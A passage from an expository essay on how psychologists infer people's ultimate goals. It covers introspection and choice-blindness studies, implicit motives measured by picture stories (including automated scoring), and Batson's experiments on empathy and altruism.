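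Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, and that a person may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. Their paper therefore gives little support to the idea that people generally don't know their own ends.

### Faces that people did not choose

The stocking study also doesn't show which individuals gave a wrong reason, because some of those who chose the pair on the far right would have done so by chance. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. This was usually the photograph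 the person had chosen, but on three of these trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one.

Of 354 swaps, people reported 46, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including those they mentioned later, the figure was at most 26 per cent. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but no research programme had taken further.

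People explained why they had chosen the swapped faces with about as much detail, emotion and confidence as they did for the faces they had actually chosen. Some mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, which cannot have been a reason for their choice. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn.

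Because the two sets of explanations were so similar, Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful explanations are what need defending. The similarity is weak evidence for this. Someone who likes dark hair can truthfully say so about a dark-haired woman they rejected for another reason. The card trick shows that people can convincingly explain a choice they did not make, but they may still know their reasons for the choices they did make.

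### Swaps that people noticed but did not mention

Johansson and colleagues relied on people to say when something was wrong. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that some had noticed and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports their two experiments. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the one in each pair that they thought had been rated more beautiful. On eight trials, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice. In the second, 23 people did much the same with black-and-white photographs of women's faces. An eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers told people that some photographs had been swapped and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

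With the colour photographs, people reported 56 per cent of the swaps as they happened. They later picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. They rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped, so they were not just guessing. With the faces, they reported 60 per cent at the time but later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not reported, and more than a third of all the pairs they picked were wrong. Grassi and colleagues combined the two experiments and estimated that people had noticed about 65 per cent of the unreported swaps. Most of the evidence for this figure comes from the colour photographs.

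In both experiments, people's pupils were wider after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when they did not report the swap. This fits the idea that they noticed but does not prove it. An earlier team had found the same widening and attributed it to mental effort in people unaware of the swap. With the faces, pupils also widened for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have reacted to something they never consciously noticed.

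The memory test is stronger evidence, at least for the colour photographs, but people may have worked out some of the answers after learning about the swaps. Before telling them about the swaps, the researchers had asked whether they noticed anything special about the first experiment. Of the 41 people, 30 mentioned the swaps, and those answers could not have been influenced by being told.

Ten people in that experiment did not mention the swaps while explaining their choices. Nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing photographs they had not chosen. Anyone who did this knowingly was not confabulating, because they did not believe the reasons they gave. They were more like the student at the nursing home, who knows why she volunteers but tells the staff something else.

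It is unclear how far this explains the original result. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had confirmed that people were not just afraid to say something odd was going on. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use card tricks, which give people better grounds to doubt their memory. People also had more chances to become suspicious with eight swaps than with three. On the first swap of the colour photographs, only 10 of the 41 people spoke up, but 31 later picked it out. The 13 per cent figure therefore probably understates how many swaps people noticed, by an unknown amount. Some confabulation probably remains, because people neither reported nor later recognised 48 of the 184 swapped faces in the second experiment.

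### Weighing up homes and films

Experimenters chose or designed the unusual situations with the stockings and the swapped faces to catch people out. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured how well people could explain more ordinary decisions. They ran five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

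In two of the studies, people made 100 choices between imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

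The researchers then used a computer model to estimate how much each attribute had counted. In its simplest form, the model gives each home a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. The person should choose the home with the higher value.

For example, suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and everything else a weight of zero. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, for a total of 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555. Home B scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, for a total of 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62, so she should choose Home B despite its poor kitchen. From 100 such choices, the researchers could infer the weights that best explained them. They also allowed for short cuts, such as considering only one attribute or counting every relevant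 attribute equally. Only 40 per cent of people used the full formula.

Finally, the researchers asked people how much they had cared about each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights from the model. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes considered only one attribute, which made their reasons easy to report. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44.

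People could have achieved this by looking back at their own choices, or by knowing what most people want in a home. To test these explanations, the researchers showed each observer all the choices one person had made and asked how that person had weighed the attributes. They paid only the observers more for accurate answers, but the choosers were still more accurate, with an average correlation that was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

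This meets the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for awareness. The observers also had more information than the outsiders in 1977, who knew nothing about what anyone had chosen. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the choosers may have used private knowledge about themselves, such as the memory of hating a small flat, instead of observing their decisions directly. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation.

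These findings are compatible with what happened in the shop. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real influence was easy to notice and seemed a plausible cause. Kitchen quality meets both conditions when it appears in a table of attributes. A person could report its weight correctly without noticing that they tended to choose whichever home was on the right. But the findings do count against Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim that people know no more than an observer about how they make decisions.

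### What a good kitchen is for

A weight measures how much kitchen quality affects a person's choice, but not why they want a good kitchen. One renter may love cooking, while another may never cook but want visitors to admire her home. If both give the kitchen a weight of 0.6 and report that weight, the researchers would count both reports as perfectly accurate.

Suppose the weight a renter gives a good kitchen equals how much she wants some further end, multiplied by how likely she thinks the kitchen is to bring it about. The cook wants to cook with a strength of 0.6 and is certain that a good kitchen would let her, so her weight is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The other renter wants admiration with a strength of 0.75 and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a good kitchen would win it, so her weight is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The two women have different ends and beliefs, but the weight leaves this out. If nothing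 else in the table bears on cooking or visitors, they will make the same choices, and we could not tell them apart by showing them another hundred pairs of homes.

An interviewer could ask each woman why the kitchen matters to her, although giving reasons can change what people prefer. The second renter might sincerely answer that she loves to cook, but the studies of homes and films don't show how often such answers are wrong. Similarly, the father who runs his daughter's baseball team could say exactly how much the team counts when he plans his weekends and still be wrong about whether he runs it for her.

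## Stories about achievement: motives measured without asking

If people's stated reasons are unreliable, investigators may do better not to ask for them. In the 1940s the psychologists David McClelland and John Atkinson began asking people to make up stories instead. In the current version of their method, the Picture Story Exercise, a person looks at four to eight pictures of people in ambiguous situations and writes a short story about each. Coders then count how often the stories touch on achievement, affiliation (friendly relations with others) or power (having an effect on other people).

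One of the pictures shows two women working in a laboratory. Suppose a student called Maya writes:

"Ruth has repeated the experiment all week because she wants a cleaner result than anyone has got before. Ellen has stayed late to keep her company. The head of the laboratory comes in and orders them to start again. It is raining outside."

The first sentence scores for achievement because Ruth is striving for excellence. If Maya had written only that Ruth repeated the experiment all week, the sentence would not score. The second sentence scores for affiliation. The third scores for power because the head controls what the others do. The mention of rain does not score. Coders usually adjust for length, so if Maya's stories contained 9 achievement images in 600 words, her achievement score would be 15 per 1,000 words.

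Schultheiss and Köllner (2021), in *Implicit motives*, describe how psychologists developed the rules for scoring stories. To find signs of a power motive, for example, David Winter exposed some people to charismatic speeches and others to neutral travel reports, then compared the stories they wrote. The scoring manual included imagery that differed between the two groups and that coders could recognise reliably. Researchers assume that someone who uses such imagery without hearing a speech has a lasting form of the motive that the speeches aroused temporarily.

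### Motives that people do not report

McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger (1989), in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?*, argued that stories and questionnaires measure different things. They called the motives measured by stories "implicit" and the motives people report about themselves "self-attributed". Maya might have a strong implicit achievement motive but say on a questionnaire that she doesn't much care about doing things well.

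If the two kinds of motive are independent, scores on one should tell us almost nothing about scores on the other. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 167 correlations from 56 samples, with 6,151 people. The average correlation, after correcting for measurement error, was 0.13. At that level, of 100 people who scored above the median on a questionnaire, about 54 would also score above the median on the stories, compared with 50 by chance. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation, and 0.04 for power, which they could not distinguish from zero.

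Köllner and Schultheiss had expected the weakest correlation for power, because people may not like to admit wanting it. But the differences between the three motives were too small to confirm this. They also found that the correlations had shrunk over the decades, so a few striking early results may have inflated the average.

The low correlation could simply reflect the difference between writing a story and ticking a box. To test this, Schultheiss and others wrote a questionnaire that used the same pictures and asked about the same themes as the stories. Its scores correlated with those from an ordinary questionnaire but not reliably with those from the stories.

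Some people's motives match what they say about themselves. Thrash and Elliot (2002) questioned whether implicit and self-attributed achievement motives are independent, and found that the two agreed more closely in people with a stronger sense of self-determination. A low average correlation is therefore compatible with some people knowing their own motives.

McClelland and his colleagues also claimed that the two kinds of motive lead to different behaviour. In a 1989 study that Schultheiss and Köllner describe, people with strong implicit achievement motives did better at arithmetic but were no more likely to volunteer to lead a group. People who described themselves as achievement-minded were more likely to volunteer but did no better at arithmetic. In a later study of affiliation, researchers filmed people chatting with an experimenter. The implicit motive predicted friendly behaviour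 such as smiling, while the self-attributed motive predicted friendly talk such as sharing personal details.

In a 1992 meta-analysis of research on achievement, William Spangler found an average correlation of only 0.09 between measures of implicit and self-attributed motives. He also found that self-attributed motives predicted behaviour particularly well when the instructions emphasised achievement, but not when nobody mentioned it. People with strong implicit motives tended to put in little effort when someone told them exactly how to do a task. Schultheiss and Köllner suggest as a rule of thumb that implicit motives predict how people perform and self-attributed motives predict what they choose and say, though they acknowledge that both sometimes affect the same performance.

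### Success that does not make people happier

In *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss (2013) studied 309 people in Germany and the United States and found that their personal goals followed their self-attributed motives much more closely than their implicit ones. So people may often commit to goals that do not suit their implicit motives.

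In the first study in *Personal Goals and Emotional Well-Being* (Brunstein, Grässmann and Schultheiss, 1998), 98 German students wrote stories about six pictures, with five minutes for each, and kept a diary of their moods. Progress towards goals that suited a student's implicit motives went with a better mood, but progress towards other goals did not. The World Database of Happiness summarises the study in *Study Brunstein et al. (1998)*.

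The second study followed 127 students for four months. Each listed two goals about achievement or influence and two about close relationships, and rated their commitment to them. Students became happier over the semester if they were committed to goals that suited their motives and had a good chance of reaching them. Strong commitment to goals that did not suit their motives predicted a decline in happiness.

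Schultheiss (2021), in *Motives and goals*, argues that goals that don't suit a person's motives do harm by taking time from goals that do. For example, a student with a strong affiliation motive might spend the semester competing for a prize. Winning it would do little for her mood, and she would have seen less of her friends. In three later studies, progress towards goals that suited people's motives correlated at about 0.50 with their well-being, while for other goals the correlation was about zero.

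This is some of the best evidence that the stories reveal something people leave out of their own accounts. If the scores were meaningless, they should not predict which successes make people happy. But the researchers did not assign anyone's motives or life goals, so some other difference between the students could explain the results. Schultheiss also helped to run many of these studies.

### Scoring by machine

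Coding stories by hand is slow, and two coders can disagree. Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, trained language models on 85,028 sentences that experts had scored. On new stories, the models' scores for each person agreed closely with the experts' scores, at 0.85 for achievement, 0.87 for power and 0.89 for affiliation. Three new coders then reviewed sentences on which the models' scores differed greatly from the original coders', and they agreed with the models 85 per cent of the time. The models' scores also reproduced the results of two experiments that had aroused people's motives.

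Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) built another model, whose scores correlated with those in Winter's training manual at close to or above 0.85, the level coders usually have to reach before they can score stories for research. But Ring (2026) writes in *Motivational Computing* that the model has trouble with idioms, metaphors and hints.

In *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026), Ring gives an example sentence from the manual in which two people laugh about the time one of them pushed the other through the ice while skating, and then the laughter fades. The manual scores the sentence for both affiliation and power. The model by Pang and colleagues found both, another model found only power, and the models by Nilsson and colleagues narrowly missed affiliation and also missed power.

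Researchers have begun to use such models on other kinds of writing. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026), a study of mental health, applied the models by Nilsson and colleagues to online posts. Ring recommends checking the scores by hand when the text differs from the model's training data. The models can make scoring faster and more consistent, but they are trained on human coders' scores, so they cannot show that the coders were right to treat these images as signs of a motive.

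### Noise or a hidden motive

The most common objection to the picture-story method is that a person's scores vary too much from one picture to the next. Psychologists usually expect that someone who scores high on one question of a test will tend to score high on the others. This is called internal consistency, and it is low in the Picture Story Exercise. Maya might fill her story about the laboratory with achievement and not mention it in a story about a ship's captain.

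One reply is that writing about a motive satisfies it for a while, so it is less likely to appear in the next story. Tests of this idea have had mixed results. *Implicit motive profile analysis* (Schultheiss and Schultheiss, 2014) offers a better reply, that the variation is part of what the method measures. A picture of a laboratory may arouse Maya's achievement motive when a picture of a ship does not, much as a person can be competitive at work but not at home. If so, she should respond to the same pictures in the same way on another day. Researchers have found that people's patterns of response remain moderately stable over two weeks, even when the pictures appear in a different order, and two larger samples gave the same result after 18 months.

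The overall scores are less stable. When people take the test twice, the correlation between their scores is 0.71 after a day, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. These correlations are high enough to compare groups, but too low to tell one person what they really want.

Unstable scores also make it harder to interpret the weak correlation with questionnaires. Random error in either measure hides some of any real relationship between them:

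observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaires)

Köllner and Schultheiss estimate a reliability of about 0.75 for questionnaires and 0.86 for the stories. But the second figure measures how well coders agree about a story, not whether Maya would write a similar one tomorrow. The correlation between story scores a month apart, 0.52, is a fairer estimate. The average correlation between stories and questionnaires was 0.095 before correcting for measurement error, so the true correlation would be 0.095 ÷ √(0.52 × 0.75), or about 0.15. It would be as high as 0.5 only if the stories' reliability were about 0.05. Random error therefore cannot explain why the two measures disagree so much.

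The formula does not account for errors that recur. Maya might write about achievement every time because she reads a lot of biographies of scientists. Her score would be stable and unrelated to her questionnaire, but it would reflect her reading habits instead of her motives. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) raises a similar objection to a test meant to measure unconscious attitudes by timing people's responses. It argues that psychologists took weak correlations between that test and self-reports as evidence of a hidden attitude, when the test might have been measuring attitudes badly.

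The best reply is that the stories also predict things that a taste for biographies would not obviously explain, such as being better at arithmetic, or happier about progress towards some goals than others. The experiments that aroused people's motives also show that a motive can change what people write. They do not show that people who write this way in ordinary conditions have a strong motive, since they may do so for other reasons.

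Different tests of the same motive also disagree. Fineman reviewed tests and questionnaires for the achievement motive and found very poor agreement between them. Schultheiss and Köllner report that two newer picture tests do not agree with the Picture Story Exercise either. They blame the newer tests, because nobody has checked whether arousing a motive changes scores on them. That is a reasonable ground for preferring the older method, but it means the case for implicit motives depends heavily on one way of measuring them.

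### Enjoying something and having it as an end

Even if the stories reveal a real motive, that motive may not be a terminal goal. Schultheiss defines a motive as a capacity to find certain things pleasant or unpleasant, and a goal as an aim that a person has in mind and can report. Someone who has never heard of chess may have the capacity to love it, but playing chess is not yet one of his ends.

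Such a capacity can guide behaviour without any end in mind. As a child, Maya felt pleasure when she solved puzzles. Because the pleasure followed effort on something difficult, difficulty itself became attractive to her, and she became more likely to repeat whatever had led to success. As an adult, she picks hard problems and works at them with enthusiasm. She never needs to want mastery and work out how to get it, which the causal account of ultimate desires requires.

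Not all researchers describe implicit motives this way. *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace* defines them as preferences for particular emotional experiences. If Maya wants the feeling of success and solves problems to get it, she does have a terminal goal, but it is the feeling rather than mastery. Murayama and Jach (2024), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, doubt that broad motives like these cause behaviour at all. They argue that such motives summarise regularities in what people do and experience, and that psychologists should look for the mental processes that produce those regularities. On their view, saying that Maya picks hard problems because of her achievement motive explains little.

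The research on happiness cannot settle whether Maya has mastery as an end, because people can enjoy things they never wanted. The difference between performance and choice is more informative. Ultimate desires work through practical reasoning, so they ought to affect what people choose. If implicit motives mainly affect how well people do a task and how much they smile, they look more like dispositions to enjoy things than like ends. But Schultheiss and Köllner also report that people with strong achievement motives prefer careers with frequent challenges, such as running a business.

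We could try to distinguish an end from a disposition to enjoy something by giving people a new belief about how to get what they supposedly want. Suppose someone tells Maya that a dull-looking job sorting samples involves a very hard puzzle. If mastery is one of her ends, believing this should be enough to make the job attractive. If she is only disposed to enjoy mastery, the job may not appeal to her until she has tried it.

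In *Goal Imagery* (1999), Schultheiss and Brunstein gave people goals that offered a chance to influence others. When people had only heard about the goal, their implicit power motives did not predict their commitment or performance. Their motives predicted both after a guided exercise in which they vividly imagined pursuing and reaching the goal. This suggests that a verbal belief about a goal is not enough to engage the motive, and that people need at least to imagine the experience. But they may also have had influence as an end all along, and only realised that the task would serve it when they pictured themselves doing it.

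Another test would be whether people work for results they will never see. Maya could spend her last hour at the laboratory correcting a difficult error, knowing that she will never learn whether she succeeded. She has a reason to stay if she wants to do difficult things well for their own sake, but little reason if she has only learned to enjoy success. A sense of duty could also keep her there, so researchers would need to check whether people with high achievement scores stay more often than equally conscientious people with low ones. Schultheiss and Köllner report that people with strong achievement motives work hard only when they can find out how well they are doing, which suggests that many of them would leave.

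The same distinction matters for the father who runs his daughter's baseball team. He says he does it for her, and he may be right even if his face lights up on the field, because he can enjoy the game without running the team for that reason. His enjoyment alone doesn't show whether he does it for her or to be back in the game. Whether he carries on after she gives up baseball would be better evidence.

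## Elaine's electric shocks: finding the ultimate goal by changing the situation

If a father keeps running a baseball team after his daughter has given up the game, he is probably not doing it for her. C. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, turned this everyday way of judging motives into an experimental method. He wanted to know whether people ever help others for the others' sake or only for their own.

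The question is hard because helping usually benefits the helper too. Bernard Mandeville wrote in 1714 that there is no merit in saving a baby about to drop into a fire, because the rescuer only avoids the pain of seeing it fall. On this account, the rescuer's ultimate goal is their own relief, and the baby's safety is an instrumental goal. The opposite account is that the rescuer's ultimate goal is the baby's safety, and the relief is an unintended consequence. Both accounts predict that the rescuer will grab the baby and feel better afterwards.

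*Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) defines psychological egoism as the view that all of a person's ultimate desires are for their own benefit, and psychological altruism as the view that some are for another person's benefit. One case of altruism would therefore refute egoism, but refuting egoism would not establish altruism, because a person might help others from an ultimate desire to do their duty.

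One old argument for egoism is that people are pleased when they get what they want, so pleasure must have been their goal. Batson and Shaw (1991) reply in *Evidence for Altruism* that even if reaching a goal always brings pleasure, it does not follow that pleasure is always the goal.

Some desires involve both the helper and the person helped. In one of May's examples, Nate sees Brenda trapped under a car and wants to be the one who saves her. May classifies such desires by who has to benefit for them to be satisfied. Only Brenda has to benefit here, so Nate's desire counts as altruistic even though he features in it. Other philosophers think desires like his are hard to classify.

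### Crossing a goal off the list

In-Mind's *Altruism*, a short article from Batson's research programme, sets out four principles for working out why someone helped:

- Asking them will not work, because people often do not know their ultimate goals or will not reveal them.
- Nobody can observe a goal directly, so we have to infer it from behaviour.
- If an action serves two possible goals, observing it cannot show which is ultimate. This is like having one equation with two unknowns.
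- If the situation changes so that the action is no longer the best route to one of the goals, and the person still does it, that goal is not ultimate.

The article cites Nisbett and Wilson for the claim that asking people is not a reliable way to learn their ultimate goals, though their stocking study provides little evidence about such goals. Batson has a better reason not to rely on what people say, which is that almost everyone would like to have helped out of kindness.

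The last principle is the elimination test. Suppose a student does all the reading for a course and stays after class to ask questions. She may be interested in the subject, or she may want a good grade. Once the teacher has handed in the grades, more questions cannot improve hers. If she keeps asking them, we can rule out the grade as her ultimate goal.

The test works because people lose interest in an instrumental goal once they no longer need it, like the executive who wanted bicycle paths only for a better public image. If the student asked questions only for her grade, she should no longer want to ask them once she stops believing that they help her grade.

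But her persistence shows only that the grade was not all she wanted. She may have wanted both the grade and the knowledge. Or she may have begun the course for the grade and become interested later, in which case the test shows what she wants now.

Her behaviour would be harder to interpret if she stopped. She might be interested in the subject but have an examination in another one the next day. A person can have an end and not act on it when something else matters more.

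### Forty-four women watch Elaine

Batson uses "empathy" to mean feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which includes feeling alarmed, anxious or upset. People who feel more empathy tend to help more. According to his empathy-altruism hypothesis, this is because empathy gives them an ultimate desire to relieve the other person's need. The most popular egoistic explanation is that empathy is unpleasant and people help in order to stop feeling it.

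Batson, Duncan and colleagues tested these explanations in the first experiment of *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). They told 44 female psychology students that each would watch over closed-circuit television as another student, Elaine, worked under unpleasant conditions, and would report her impressions of how Elaine worked. Elaine was actually an actor on videotape. She tried to do a task while apparently receiving electric shocks at random intervals.

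Elaine was clearly suffering. After her second trial she told the assistant, Martha, that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. Martha wondered whether the woman watching might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the woman if she would.

The researchers varied empathy by changing how similar Elaine seemed to each woman. Each woman had filled in a questionnaire about her values and interests several weeks earlier. Before watching the video, she read one that Elaine had supposedly completed. Half the women read answers very like their own, which should have made them feel more empathy, and half read very different answers.

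The researchers also varied how easily the women could leave. They told half of them that if they did not take Elaine's place, they would have to watch eight more trials. They told the others they were free to go.

If women who felt empathy wanted to end their own discomfort, more of them should have left when leaving was easy, since that would be less painful than taking electric shocks. If they wanted Elaine's suffering to end, an easy exit should have made no difference, because leaving would not help her. Both explanations predict that women who felt little empathy would help less when they could easily leave, since their main motive would be to relieve their own distress.

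This is the proportion who offered to take the shocks, with 11 women in each group:

| | Elaine is different (less empathy) | Elaine is similar (more empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving is easy | 18% | 91% |
| Leaving is difficult | 64% | 82% |

Among women who had little in common with Elaine, seven out of 11 offered to help when they could not leave, but only two out of 11 did when leaving was easy, which shows that the chance to leave was a real temptation. Among women who resembled her, nine out of 11 offered to help when they could not leave, and ten out of 11 did when they could.

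This inference did not require the women to explain their behaviour. If asked, many would probably have said that they felt sorry for Elaine, which fits both explanations.

With such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Suppose that being able to leave really reduced helping from 82 to 70 per cent among women who felt empathy. A group of 11 would still contain ten or more helpers about one time in nine. But Batson's team ran six such experiments in all, using two ways of varying how easily people could leave and two kinds of need. When helping was moderately demanding, people who felt empathy still helped when they could easily leave.

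The exception was an experiment in which the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", where even people who reported a lot of empathy helped less when they could leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is compatible with altruism, because a person can want Elaine's suffering to end and want even more to avoid severe pain. But then a refusal to help is weak evidence against the hypothesis whenever helping requires a sacrifice.

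### Leaving the room but not the memory

The experiments rely on the assumption that a woman who walked out would have expected to feel better. This is plausible for someone who was upset only by seeing the shocks, but someone who felt empathy might have expected to worry about Elaine all evening. If your mother were in grave distress, you would not expect to stop thinking about her as soon as you left the room. A selfish person who expected to keep worrying would take the shocks even if she were free to leave, because only helping would give her peace of mind.

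If so, the elimination test failed to remove the intended goal. The test depends on what people believe about their situation, but the researchers had changed only how easily people could physically get away.

Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, addressed this by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy was still associated with more helping when people expected this to be easy. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a chapter from Batson's later work, reports that both experiments of this kind supported altruism. Together with the earlier studies, they are evidence that the wish to escape an unpleasant feeling does not explain well why people help strangers in laboratories. They are weaker evidence about the mother, whom people would not expect to forget.

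### Befriending Janet in secret

Perhaps people help because they fear that others will think badly of them if they don't. An egoist can explain why empathy makes a difference by adding that people expect more disapproval when they ignore someone they feel for.

Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) tested this explanation by letting people refuse in secret. Students read two notes from "Janet Arnold", a first-year student from another state, who wrote that she was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. The researchers asked some students to imagine how Janet felt, and the others to stay objective and concentrate on how she got her message across. The students then received an unexpected invitation to spend time with Janet over the next month as part of a study of long-term relationships.

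In the secret condition, Janet's notes arrived in a sealed envelope and the students believed that nobody else would read them. They filled in their questionnaires anonymously and returned their answer to the invitation in another sealed envelope, addressed to a professor who, as far as they knew, did not know that Janet was lonely. Janet would not learn about the invitation unless they accepted it. In the public condition, the experimenter would see everything and Janet would know if they refused.

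The students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time in both conditions. In another study by the same team, every refusal was secret, and participants who reported more empathy also offered more help. So fear of disapproval did not seem to explain why empathy led to helping.

McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) tried to repeat the experiment with 280 undergraduates in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* and got a less clear result. Neither imagining the lonely student's feelings nor being able to refuse in secret significantly changed how much help people offered, although those who reported more empathy offered more. They called this a partially successful replication. In an earlier version of the paper, they described the original experiments as too small and said that the new results "sit uneasily" with the original findings.

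The new result makes the elimination test harder to use. Fultz and colleagues had increased helping by getting people to imagine Janet's feelings, then checked whether secrecy removed the increase. In the replication there was no clear increase to remove. The remaining evidence is a correlation between reported empathy and helping, but people who report more empathy may differ from others in many ways. Still, if fear of disapproval were the main reason students help, we would expect secrecy to have reduced their offers.

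McCauley and colleagues also found signs that people's motives differed. Those who endorsed a principle of caring for others seemed genuinely concerned about the lonely student, while those who liked to display their moral character seemed to help partly to avoid disapproval. So two people might offer Janet the same three hours for different ends, and a group average would not show this.

Small samples are a general worry with this research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, as some reassurance, a preregistered 2018 study by McAuliffe and colleagues with 680 online participants. It clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. But egoists accept this link too, so the study does not show what empathic people ultimately want.

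### Guilt, pride and good news

A secret refusal protects people from other people's disapproval but not from their own. To test whether empathic people help others in order to avoid guilt, Batson's team looked for situations that would give people a good excuse for not helping. In one experiment, students could offer to take another student's shocks, but only if they first passed a qualifying test. The researchers told some of them that most people passed and others that most people failed.

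When the test is hard, a person who only wants to avoid guilt can volunteer, make little effort and fail, and nobody will blame them. Batson and Shaw report that people who felt little empathy did worse on the test when they thought it was hard, as if they were doing this. People who felt a lot of empathy did better when they thought it was hard. This is difficult to explain if they only wanted an excuse, because trying harder made them more likely to have to take the shocks.

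People might instead help in order to feel proud of themselves. If so, they should be disappointed when someone else solves the problem first. The researchers led people to expect that they could save another student from shocks without giving anything up, then told some of them that they would not get the chance. Among those who felt empathy, mood improved more when the student escaped the shocks than when she did not, whether or not they had done anything to help. Like May's Nate, they may have liked the idea of being the one to help, but they seem to have cared more that the student was spared.

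But their good mood could have been the goal. Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland suggested in 1989 that empathic people help in order to share in the other person's joy. They tested this by telling some people that they would find out whether their help had worked and telling others that they would not.

Empathic people in this experiment helped more than others even when they expected no news. But the researchers had failed to create the intended difference in empathy, so they regrouped people by how much more empathy than distress they reported. In the new analysis, empathy made no difference to helping when people expected no news. Batson and Shaw thought the original analysis favoured altruism, but had little confidence in it.

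Batson's team also told participants that a person in need had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being much better by the time of a second interview, then let them choose between hearing that interview and hearing one with somebody else. People who wanted good news should have chosen the second interview more often as the chance of improvement rose. Empathic people chose it more often than others did, but not more often as the chance rose. This suggests that they wanted to know how the person was, even when the news would probably be bad.

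Batson's team also tried to detect what people were thinking about as they decided whether to help. They asked participants to name the ink colour of words, which people do more slowly when a word relates to something on their minds. Among empathic people, helping was correlated with slower responses to words about the victim's troubles, such as "loss" and "adopt", but not to words about reward or guilt. This is weaker evidence than the other experiments provide, because someone who wanted to relieve the victim's suffering as a means to their own comfort would also have that suffering in mind.

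### Seeing oneself in the other person

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, objected that empathic people may not see the person they help as entirely separate from themselves. If so, helping that person might be a way of looking after themselves.

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues asked 90 students to describe a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much they would do to help, from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their empathy and their sense of "oneness" with the person. To measure oneness, the researchers asked which of several pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represented the relationship, and how far the students would use the word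 "we" to describe it.

Empathy correlated with helping at 0.45 and oneness at 0.76. When Cialdini and colleagues took both into account, oneness uniquely explained 30 per cent of the variation in helping, and empathy less than half of one per cent. The pattern was the same among 74 students who imagined that the person had died and left two orphaned children, and among 263 students who considered both situations and a third.

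These results show that students say they would do more for people they are close to, which is not surprising. The circles and the word "we" may simply measure closeness. Many people also think they have a duty to take in a sister but not a classmate. Nobody actually had to give up a spare room, so the study measured what the students thought they would do.

Even if people do feel at one with those they help, this probably does not make their help selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sophia, who saves money at 30 for herself at 70. Her saving is self-interested because the old woman will be Sophia. But a student who picks two overlapping circles does not believe that she *is* her brother, and Cialdini and colleagues do not suggest that people confuse their bodies or circumstances with those of others. If she wants her brother to have somewhere to live, her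 desire is satisfied only if he benefits, which makes it altruistic by May's standard.

Researchers also dispute the evidence. Batson's team ran two experiments designed to avoid methodological problems in Cialdini's, and found that empathy did lead to helping. *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, a reply from Cialdini's side, argued that the new experiments had not dealt with all the reasonable alternatives to altruism, and that empathy by itself leads to superficial helping at best. If this is right, Batson may have found a real but weak end, which people act on when helping is easy.

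### Goals that were never on the list

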